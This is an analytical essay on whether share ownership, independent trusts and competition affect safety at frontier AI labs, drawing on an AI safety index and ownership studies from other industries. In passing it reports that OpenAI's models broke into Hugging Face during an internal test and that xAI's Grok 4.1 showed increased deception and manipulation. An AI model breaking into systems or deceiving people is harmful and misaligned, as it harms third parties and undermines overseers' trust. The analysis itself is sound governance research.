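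### How the trust has used its power

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic gave the trust the necessary seats in time, but the trust has been slow to fill them. The trust appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, and its fourth seat was still empty six months later, when Anthropic filed for the largest change in its ownership since the trust began.

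The trust has also had difficulty keeping its seats filled. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert in law and international affairs, joined in January 2026 and had left by October. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October, five days before the prospectus appeared (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other two trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty. Two of the four trustees had therefore served for less than five months when the company went public.

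The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. This keeps investors from appointing them, but it also means nobody outside the trust can replace trustees who do nothing, which leaves public criticism as the main check on them.

Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke and Fontaine know a lot about how institutions fail, which is useful for choosing directors. But trustees who can't judge a technical warning will depend on Anthropic's staff to explain it, much as OpenAI's old board depended on Altman. The OpenAI Foundation has an advantage here because both of its directors who don't sit on the company's board are AI researchers.

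In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both, and neither works for Anthropic. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, and so has long experience with products that can't be sold until regulators judge them safe. But two part-time directors with other careers are a small team to oversee the risks of frontier models.

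The trustees reportedly supported Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model, which meant giving up some sales. This suggests that they favour caution, but it doesn't show what they would do if management wanted to go ahead with a wider release, because management already favoured the limit. There is no known case of the trust forcing Anthropic to do something its executives opposed.

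Anthropic's first *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a two-page commentary from the trustees. The company plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. A trustee who disagreed with the company could say so in the commentary, though the company publishes the report.

### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic made its most important change of course on safety in February 2026, before the listing, when it dropped its commitments to pause training unilaterally. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set rules for matching its safeguards to its models' abilities. The policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that supporters compared this to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, and that employees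 repeatedly used the image to reassure a critic.

Anthropic was able to change the commitment because it was in the company's own policy, not in its certificate of incorporation. The trust existed for this kind of conflict between caution and commercial success, but it did not prevent the change.

It is harder to tell whether share ownership caused the change. Anthropic's returns had no cap in 2023 either, so its ownership terms can't explain why it made the promise and then withdrew it. But Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion when it published the policy to about $1.4 trillion at the offer price three years later, so its founders stood to lose far more money from a pause. Competition also became much fiercer over the same period, which would have made the promise harder to keep for a lab with any kind of owner.

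Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for other labs. But Anthropic says a slowdown would be useful only if it applied to the whole industry, because a lab that stopped alone would lose its influence to less careful rivals. Anthropic also tells investors that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and that its business will lose to competitors if it fails to do so.

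Critics attacked that plan on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week.

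The main accusation is fair in that Anthropic openly describes self-improving AI as both a danger and a business plan. The signatories, who range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, disagree about what should happen instead. The statement is also about Anthropic's conduct, not its ownership. A nonprofit that believed it had to stay ahead of careless rivals might have behaved the same way.

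Dario Amodei has proposed that all AI labs slow down together, so that no lab has to stop alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November 2026, calls for laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such laws would cost Anthropic money, but they would cost its rivals money too, so they would hurt Anthropic's share price much less than pausing alone would.

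His proposals are therefore some evidence that he will make sacrifices for safety, but they don't show that he would accept being overtaken. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a draft bill leaked from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have cancelled so many state laws. That provision would have helped a company that wanted a single manageable set of rules, but a company that wanted the strictest possible rules would have had no obvious reason to include it.

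### Have the founders replaced investor pressure with their own interest?

The founders' control removes some pressure. No hedge fund can buy shares and vote out a cautious director, and no rival can force the kind of takeover that causes amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's model. If the founders delay the release of an AI model and the share price halves, nobody can force them to reverse the decision.

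Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but they also own about $139 billion of its shares. Until they have given most of that away, each of them would gain more from a higher share price than almost any outside investor.

Anthropic's founders, as shareholders, do have one advantage over directors with no stake in the company. Fried complained to Fortune (2026) that Ben & Jerry's directors could do as they liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever". The founders would suffer heavily from damage to Anthropic, which makes them less likely to wreck the company for a principle, but also less likely to sacrifice its growth for safety.

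A founder may also have almost all their wealth in Anthropic, which would give them a stronger selfish reason than a venture capital firm has to avoid a disaster that would destroy the company. They would have much less selfish reason to avoid harms that the company would survive, which could include serious ones because it is worth $1.4 trillion.

The founders' beliefs may matter as much as their wealth. People who left other jobs to build a safer lab will naturally think the world is better off if that lab leads. This belief favours releasing models quickly, and would even if they had given away every share. It may also make them stop when their own tests alarm them, which an investor with no interest in safety might not do. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, credits Anthropic with bold stands that have had a substantial cost.

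Outside investors could still decide a safety question if the founders disagreed. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose a shareholder proposed restoring the commitment to pause, and three founders were in favour, three against and one undecided. The Class A shareholders, most of whom bought their shares to make money, would then decide the outcome.

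## Do labs without an independent body behave less safely?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Expert reviewers rate all three below Anthropic and OpenAI on safety, as critics of ordinary shareholder ownership would expect. But Google DeepMind comes close to OpenAI, while xAI is far behind both, so the lack of an independent body can't explain most of the differences between labs.

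### Who controls the other three labs

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, whose parent is the listed company Alphabet. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running the lab in August 2026 and became its chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

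Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, left at the same time to start a public benefit corporation, which he told the New York Times might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Senior insiders rarely admit that a listed owner limits their choices, though Dean was talking about scientific research, not safety.

Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta and about 13% of the economic interest, according to *Pre-declaration* (2026), a statement by the pension investor Railpen of how it would vote. Anthropic's founders similarly have 50.1% of the general votes and about 10% of the shares. The main formal difference is that Anthropic's trust can elect four directors and nobody at Meta has that power.

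Meta's shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg would like more say. *Meta AGM Results* reports that a shareholder proposal on the company's unequal voting rights won 26.5% of the vote, which must have been at least two-thirds of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's. But a proposal for oversight of Meta's use of data in AI won only 10.2%, and one on data protection and chatbots won 6.6%. Most of the other shareholders evidently opposed those two proposals, so giving them control would not obviously have made Meta more careful with AI.

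Elon Musk's xAI began as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's version of a PBC) a month later, and gave up that status in May 2024. It continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for another year. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. Musk had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when the company published its plans to list, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a later version of the filing, states that Musk would still control the election of the whole board after the share sale.

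Meta and xAI therefore show how a lab behaves when one founder runs it and no independent body can object, not how it behaves when ordinary investors run it.

### How the labs compare

The details of xAI's legal history come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is also the most thorough recent comparison of the labs' conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0, and the overall score is the average across the six areas. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's stock market listing.

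| Lab | Independent body | Overall score | Named outside organisations that tested the model | A weakness the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | 1 | Weakened its promise to pause on its own |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | 5 | Leaders can overrule the safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.01 | 3 | Unclear who could halt a release against executives' wishes |
| Meta | No | 1.32 | 8 | Framework gives the board no power over releases |
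| xAI | No | 0.65 | None reported | Crossing a danger threshold triggers no set response |

The other four companies (three Chinese labs and Mistral of France) are also ordinary for-profit companies and scored between 0.33 and 0.88. The two labs with an independent body took the top two of the nine places. If structure had nothing to do with the ranking, directly or indirectly, the chance of this result would be 1 in 36.

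The gaps between the scores give less support to the claim. OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind, which scored 1.36 points higher than xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in risk assessment, the area most relevant to whether a model is safe to release.

All five labs in the table, but none of the other four companies, have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The five also publish safety reports on their models, but the quality of these varies widely. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, which included no data on whether its model could speed up AI research. xAI's own report on Grok 4.1 recorded an increase in deception and manipulation, and set no limit on either.

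Outside testing poorly fits the expectation that labs without an independent body behave less safely. xAI reported none, but among the other four labs in the table, Meta named the most outside testers and Anthropic the fewest. Testing by many organisations can still be shallow, though, and Anthropic's one tester, the UK AI Security Institute, could read the model's full written reasoning. Meta's testers finished before its staff began using the model widely, while OpenAI's finished after its staff had done so. Finishing later is worse because a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face attack later showed. None of the nine companies reported hiring independent experts to check its own safety evaluations.

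Labs with and without an independent body have also discouraged criticism. Of the nine labs, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But OpenAI used similar agreements until 2024, when a nonprofit board still had full control of the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI do better than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI on restraint that costs money. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, whereas xAI has promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints". Anthropic also limited the release of Mythos, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. The other three labs have no equally prominent case since 2023. The delay to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was months late in August 2026, is not evidence of caution, because Axios' sources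 attributed it partly to low morale.

The American government prompted some delays. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because the government asked it to, and the government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models. A lab also can't hold back a dangerous model unless it has one. Anthropic and OpenAI have often had the most capable models, so they have had more opportunities to show restraint than xAI has.

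### When the pattern reversed

In 2022 the labs did almost the opposite of what the claim about shares predicts. Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA the year before but had not opened it to the public. Anthropic had also built a chatbot and was holding it back, although its trust did not yet elect any directors. OpenAI, which had a controlling nonprofit board and capped returns, released ChatGPT in November.

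OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot, according to *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis and DeepMind. OpenAI's independent directors did not restrain the company, and at least one of them, Helen Toner, learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

Google's caution was probably partly commercial. It earned most of its money from advertising, much of it alongside search results, and a chatbot that invented facts could have damaged that business. OpenAI had no such business to protect. Section two describes this situation, in which owners with a lot to lose have a selfish reason to wait.

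That caution ended after ChatGPT succeeded. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. A month later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby. Google had the same owners before and after, so a change in ownership can't explain why it sped up.

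### Why the scores cannot isolate ownership

Nine companies is a very small sample, and only two have an independent body. The companies also have financial ties to each other. Google owns part of Anthropic, and SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, so a pause at Anthropic could cost the owners of two rival labs money.

A more serious problem is that the people who chose the unusual structures were worried about AI. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic might have run careful labs under any ownership, in which case their beliefs led to both the structure and the conduct.

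Google DeepMind provides a little evidence that founders' beliefs matter more than the rules they work under. Its leaders also wanted an independent structure, and one co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, pressed Google especially hard for an ethics and safety board. They did not get a lasting one, so DeepMind is roughly an example of a safety-minded lab without that structure. Its score is only slightly below OpenAI's.

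However, a lab whose caution depends on its leaders' beliefs can lose that caution when they leave. Hassabis had said he would support a pause in AI development. His successor promised in a first memo to staff to build AI responsibly, but also called for "absolute intention and velocity". If Google DeepMind's scores fall over the next few years while those of Anthropic and OpenAI hold steady, that would be evidence that a formal structure preserves caution after the founders step back.

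The index is also partly circular as evidence for critics of shareholder ownership, because one of its indicators is company structure, and its examples of good structure include capped returns and PBC status. A lab can therefore score higher for having an independent body, even if that body does nothing. However, leaving out the governance grades and averaging the other five letter grades changes no lab's average by more than about a tenth of a point and keeps the five labs in the table in the same order.

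The effect of disclosure on the grades is harder to remove. The reviewers relied mainly on what companies publish, supplemented by a survey, so a secretive lab with good safeguards would look much like a lab with none. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between December 2025 and July 2026, and for the first time it did not answer the survey. Its silence may explain some of the fall but not all of it, because reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so a lab's reputation may have affected its grade.

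### Competition as the rival explanation

Competition can make a lab rush even if nobody there owns shares. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a lab that waits loses customers, staff and influence, but the delay may not make the world safer because the rival's model will be available anyway.

The best evidence for this explanation is that very different labs have changed in the same direction. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Between 2024 and 2026 all four also reversed their bans on military use. Two of these labs have an independent body and two don't, so having one can't explain the changes they all made.

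Share ownership could still have made all four labs less willing to pause, because their employees own shares and AI companies have become far more valuable. Competition and share ownership also reinforce each other, since losing to a rival is worse for someone whose wealth depends on winning.

Financial pressure also complicates the comparison. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that DeepMind felt no "immediate pressure" to make hasty decisions about sources of revenue such as advertisements. OpenAI was testing advertisements at the time and expected to lose $14 billion that year. A lab with a rich corporate parent may therefore face less financial pressure than one that is overseen by a nonprofit and has to satisfy investors.

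To separate the effects of competition and ownership, researchers would need to compare labs before and after one of them changed its ownership terms. Suppose OpenAI had tested its models for ten weeks before it removed the return caps and for six weeks afterwards, while Google DeepMind had gone from ten weeks to seven over the same period with no change of owner. Competition would probably explain three weeks of OpenAI's four-week reduction, and removing the caps could explain only the remaining week.

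Nobody has published figures good enough for this calculation. The index reports that the longest access OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks. That shows no sign of a difference, but it covers only one moment. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, while Google DeepMind's stayed at C. OpenAI's drop means very little, because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The December grades also came after the restructuring, so they can't be used as a baseline from before it.

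Labs' behavior could also help show whether competition or share ownership matters more. If competition is the main cause, a lab with a comfortable lead should slow down, and labs should cut their testing when a close rival is about to release something. If share ownership matters more, the leader should keep hurrying, because each release still raises the share price. Managers with large holdings should also push harder for release than colleagues with small ones who have seen the same test results.

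Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blames the labs' poor grades on a lack of regulation, Fortune (2025) reported. A law that slowed every lab equally would be the clearest test of whether competition or the financial motive is the problem, because no lab would fall behind by obeying it. If competition is the problem, labs should mostly welcome such a law and stop cutting corners once it applies. If their leaders looked for ways around it, the financial motive would be a much better explanation.

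Better evidence may come from Illinois, which from 2028 will require developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow the state's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must have no financial interest in the lab, and the lab must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the findings. Researchers could then compare OpenAI with Meta using records that neither company had selected for publication.

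## What do other industries show about ownership and safety?

Economists have compared safety before and after ownership changes in other industries, which nobody can yet do for AI labs. When a nursing home or a nuclear reactor changes owners, regulators keep counting deaths, fires and injuries there. Researchers can compare how these counts change at those sites with how they change at similar sites that kept their owners, a method called difference-in-differences.

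The results are mixed. More patients died after private equity firms bought American nursing homes, but nuclear reactors had, if anything, fewer accidents after they passed to companies with a stronger profit motive. Most of these studies compare one profit-seeking owner with another whose profit motive is stronger. Few compare shareholders with owners who have no stake in the profits, which is the comparison that matters most for OpenAI.

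### Patients under new owners

Private equity firms buy companies, largely with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 nursing homes that such firms acquired in 128 deals, out of about 12,400 for-profit homes in the United States. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients from 2000 to 2017, most of them recovering from a hospital procedure. Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, paid for their stays.

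In the simplest comparison, deaths rose by only about 2% after private equity firms bought nursing homes. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients after the buyouts, which would hide some of the harm. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on people's tendency to choose a nursing home nearby (the median distance was 4.8 miles). Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm is close to a matter of luck, so it can stand in for random assignment. By this method, going to a home owned by a private equity firm raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by about two percentage points, or 11%. The researchers estimated a total of about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

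The homes cut hours by 3% for nursing assistants, who move, clean and talk to patients. They added registered nurses for the sickest patients, whose care does not seem to have worsened. Most of the extra deaths were among lower-risk patients. The homes' interest payments also more than tripled.

The 11% figure depends on the assumption that how near a patient lives to a private equity home is a matter of luck. Patients who lived nearer to one and those who lived farther away were almost identical in age, sex and measured illness, which supports that assumption. It is less clear whether the result would hold for homes that the firms chose not to buy, since they preferred large homes in cities. Gupta and colleagues also mention an earlier study of five chains in Ohio, by Huang and Bowblis, that found little evidence of falling quality, though it did not look at deaths.

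Dialysis clinics, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, show a similar pattern. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 1,200 independent clinics that large chains bought over a twelve-year period. The chains replaced nurses with less skilled technicians and gave each employee 11.7% more patients. They also more than doubled the dose of an anaemia drug that Medicare paid for by the unit. Patients became 4.2% more likely to go into hospital in any given month, and the survival rate of new patients fell by 1.3% to 2.9%, depending on the time horizon. However, the clinics got slightly better at clearing waste from the blood.

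Some of these clinics had been nonprofits, so the study comes unusually close to testing what happens when shareholders take over a nonprofit. Most of the changes were about the same size at former nonprofits as at clinics that had been independent businesses. The main exceptions were drug doses and the use of technicians, which rose more at the former nonprofits because the independent businesses already behaved a little like the chains. Being a nonprofit had therefore made some difference, but much less than the takeover did.

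Part of the reason is that independent clinics stood to profit less from the anaemia drug. The chains bought it at a discount, so an independent clinic that gave the same doses would have earned only 55% as much profit on the drug while running the same medical risks. Chains also bring in new managers and standard procedures, so the study doesn't show how much of the harm came from the profit motive alone.

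### Profit forecasts and executives' pay

In a listed company, shareholders influence managers mostly through the share price, which tends to fall when the company earns less than stock market analysts forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) studies workplace injuries at companies that only just meet the forecast. It uses injury records from 868 American companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 observations that each cover one workplace in one year.

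Caskey and Ozel write in a summary of the study that about one in 24 workers was injured at companies that met or narrowly beat earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. After they allowed for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at the companies that met or narrowly beat forecasts. Injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in spending that managers can easily postpone, such as training and maintenance. Ozel said of managers, "They might decide to risk injuries" (Magelssen, 2017, *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*).

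This is a correlation, and companies that narrowly beat a forecast may be overstretched for other reasons. But the comparison group includes any company that cut corners and still missed its forecast, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

More attention from the stock market is not harmful in itself. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. The danger seems to come from having to meet a specific financial target by a set date.

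Executives' pay can create a similar pressure. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so the holder keeps the difference if the share price rises and lets the option lapse if it falls. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of 386 chief executives at companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, from 2004 to 2011. They measured options as a share of each executive's pay over two years and counted product recalls in the following year. The recalls involved a risk to health, from reversible illness to death, according to *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* (Morgenson, 2015).

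Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a finding that raising stock options from 25% to 75% of pay was associated with a 35% higher probability of a recall. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a responsible company also recalls a product when it finds a defect. A company with no recalls might make excellent products or might be keeping quiet about bad ones.

The link almost disappeared for chief executives who had founded their companies. The researchers suggest that founders care more about protecting what they built than about a large payout. That is mildly encouraging for Anthropic. Its founders also hold ordinary shares, which lose value when a gamble fails, but the study did not test shares. Also, Meta and xAI, which each answer to one dominant founder, scored well below Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index.

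A change in accounting rules allows a better test of whether pay causes the harm. From 2005, American companies had to count stock options as an expense, and they gave executives fewer of them. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) used this as a natural experiment, since the rule had nothing to do with safety. Workplace misconduct became rarer and less serious afterwards, according to *Are CEOs Encouraged to Take Too Much Risk?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), their summary of an earlier version of the paper.

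*Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (O'Sullivan, Veeraraghavan and Zolotoy, 2025) used the same rule to study ordinary employees and found nearly the opposite. Giving them stock options led to fewer injuries, which the paper attributes to staff staying longer and cooperating more. A Rutgers research brief (2024) also links employee share ownership to workplace safety, with an effect about as large as a trade union's.

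The findings for executives and employees are compatible because the two groups face different risks of injury. A factory worker with stock options who follows the safety rules also protects themselves, while the chief executive works away from the danger. AI researchers who own shares are closer to the chief executive's position, because if their lab releases a dangerous model, most of the people harmed will be strangers.

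### Reactors and factories that became safer

Starting in the late 1990s, some American states opened electricity generation to competition. Utilities with state-regulated prices transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors, mostly to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these companies would ignore safety to make a quick profit.

Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared 103 reactors, about half of which changed hands, and found no sign that safety worsened under new owners. After a transfer, fires fell by 46%, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator fell by 35%, and unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 17%. Workers' exposure to radiation also fell. The estimates are imprecise, and chance could explain any one of these declines, but the data rule out a rise of more than about 6%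 in enforcement actions or unplanned power changes. The reactors also produced more electricity after a transfer. For a given level of output, unplanned power changes fell by 28% and enforcement actions by 42%, and neither decline is likely to be due to chance. The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), also concludes that safety improved.

Hausman's explanation is that an idle reactor loses a lot of money. Running a reactor cost about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, while fossil-fuel plants cost about 4.1 cents and usually set the market price. A regulated utility could pass much of the cost of an outage on to its customers, but the new owners had to bear it themselves, so they had more reason to maintain the equipment. Much of the maintenance that prevents outages also prevents accidents.

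The transfers did not change the safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations some inspectors permanently at plants and can order an unsafe reactor to shut down. Operators also inspect one another through an industry body they set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when they realised that an accident at one plant could close every plant.

Hausman could not measure the risk of a meltdown, the harm people fear most, because meltdowns are too rare. She also identifies site security and spent fuel storage as areas an owner might neglect, because failures there need not stop the plant from selling power. The earlier owners were largely investor-owned utilities, so the study is evidence about exposing existing shareholders to competition, not about introducing shareholder ownership.

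Private equity firms made other workplaces safer, despite the poor results at their nursing homes. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) linked 244 buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007 to injury records from 13,452 workplaces. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0%, relative to similar workplaces in the same industry, from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it. Fewer surprise inspections found violations, so underreporting probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

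The owners gained from this. Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is typically the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored every level of the business more closely.

Injuries fell most at companies that analysts and short-term investors had watched most closely. In an earlier draft, Cohn and colleagues found a decline only after buyouts of listed companies, not of companies that were already private. No longer having to meet the stock market's deadlines may therefore have made the work safer, which would fit with Caskey and Ozel's results. Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Their estimates also suggest that injuries fell less when the buyout left the company with more debt. As with the nursing homes, the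 buyers chose their targets, and they may have chosen badly run companies that were easy to improve.

### Companies that belong to foundations

The closest parallels to the OpenAI Foundation are in Denmark, where charitable foundations control several of the largest companies. Typically, a founder gives the foundation shares with extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has roughly three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but little more than a quarter of the shares, and the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in much the same way. Other investors can buy shares on the stock market, with no cap on their returns, but they can't outvote the foundation. As at other nonprofits, the foundation's directors can't take the profits for themselves.

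Henry Hansmann, whose theory of nonprofits appears in section two, and the Danish economist Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as comparable firms, even though nobody at the top gets rich by running them well. Thomsen's research with other colleagues finds that these companies also borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer.

Hansmann and Thomsen studied foundation-owned Danish companies and found better financial results where there was more "managerial distance", meaning roughly that different people ran the foundation and the company. OpenAI has done the opposite by putting most of its Foundation's directors on the company's board as well, and the Danish evidence gives some reason to doubt that this was wise.

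All of that research is about money and stability. It does not compare recalls, injuries or accidents at foundation-owned companies with those at similar firms, so whether foundation control makes a company safer is still unknown. Their low debt is a hopeful sign, because care got worse mainly at the nursing homes with larger financial liabilities. Their long survival is more ambiguous, because it could come from avoiding disasters or from being hard to take over.

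Foundations can use their votes to change a company's board. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen steeply, its chair and six other directors announced that they would leave because they disagreed with the Novo Nordisk Foundation about how far to change the board. The foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit board made a comparable decision in 2023 but could not uphold it. However, the Danish foundation wanted the company to compete better, and nobody had to give up profits for the sake of outsiders.

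### What separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones

Private equity ownership is associated with better safety in some studies and worse safety in others, so the type of owner can't be the whole explanation. The conditions in which the companies operated also differed in several ways.

| Setting | Safety after the change | Does an accident cost the owner income? | What can inspectors do? | Can the people at risk protect themselves? |
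|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Worse | Seldom | Rate homes and enforce care standards | Hardly; many are frail, and ratings barely affect their choice |
| Dialysis clinics | Worse | Seldom; higher drug doses raised it | Enforce Medicare's standards | Hardly; patients rarely switch |
| Nuclear reactors | Better, or no worse | Yes, at once | Shut the plant | No |
| Workplaces after buyouts | Better | Partly, through fines and insurance | Issue fines | Partly, especially through unions |

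The clearest difference between these cases is how safety affects the owner's income. A reactor with a fire in its turbine hall stops earning money. When a nursing home patient dies, the home can fill the bed, and the government, which supplies 75% of an average home's revenue, pays the usual rate for the next patient. The dialysis clinics earned more from the riskier treatment.

Competition protects people only if they can see a decline in quality and act on it. Customers' judgement can't explain the reactors' record, because people who live near a plant can't check its valves and electricity is the same whoever generates it. But the lack of pressure from customers does help to explain the harm to dialysis patients. In 98.4% of the months that Eliason and colleagues observed, a patient went to the same clinic the following month. Takeovers did not make patients leave, and the harm was just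 as large where the clinic still had local rivals.

Lawsuits seem to have been a weak protection. As of 2010, operators of American reactors had to buy $375 million of private insurance, and after an accident they would pay about $112 million per reactor into a shared pool. With 104 reactors, this capped the industry's liability at about $12 billion, and the federal government was responsible for the rest. Reactors did not become less safe despite this cap. DaVita, a large dialysis chain, made at least four legal settlements of more than $100 million each in ten years. Eliason and colleagues wonder whether large chains take more risks because they can afford the lawsuits, though they found no direct evidence of it.

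Having inspectors is also not enough. Nursing homes have them too, yet the homes' official ratings fell after the buyouts, and the lower ratings didn't drive many patients away. Nuclear inspectors have much more power because they can be on site every day and the regulator can shut down the plant.

Comparisons within a single study are more convincing than a pattern drawn from four industries, because the industries differ in so many other ways. Among companies that only just met their profit forecasts, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates about 6.4% lower in heavily unionised industries, and nearly 5% lower in states where insuring workers against injury costs employers more. Companies that did a lot of business with the government, which can refuse contracts to firms with poor safety records, also did better. In the nursing homes, quality fell mainly where Medicare supplied an above-average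 share of revenue. Each of these results links safety either to how much an accident costs the owner or to someone's power to object.

Other private equity deals fit the pattern. Cohn and colleagues cite a study by Bernstein and Sheen that found restaurants' health ratings improved after buyouts. At colleges, by contrast, buyouts raised tuition and student debt while graduation rates fell, according to work by Eaton and others that Eliason and colleagues describe. Students can't easily judge a degree until they have paid for it, whereas diners can soon switch restaurants.

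### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

Like a nuclear plant, an AI lab loses money whenever its product stops working. Its owners therefore have good reason to prevent failures that customers notice, such as an agent deleting a company's files, and this work can make a model safer in general. Other dangers don't interrupt service, just as poorly stored fuel doesn't stop a power plant from running. A model that helps one user plan an attack still works for everybody else. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were running in an internal test, and no paying customer lost access to anything.

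California later sued OpenAI over the attack, so accidents can cost a lab's owners money. But those costs come slowly and depend on someone tracing the harm, whereas delaying a release costs money from the first day. The incentive before a release therefore looks more like the one in the dialysis clinics, where the riskier choice made money immediately.

Inspection of AI labs is also closer to that of nursing homes than to that of nuclear reactors. No American regulator has inspectors inside the labs who can stop a training run. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but only once a year. Dario Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training would bring labs closer to the nuclear system. Hausman's results suggest that owners can still increase their output under such a system.

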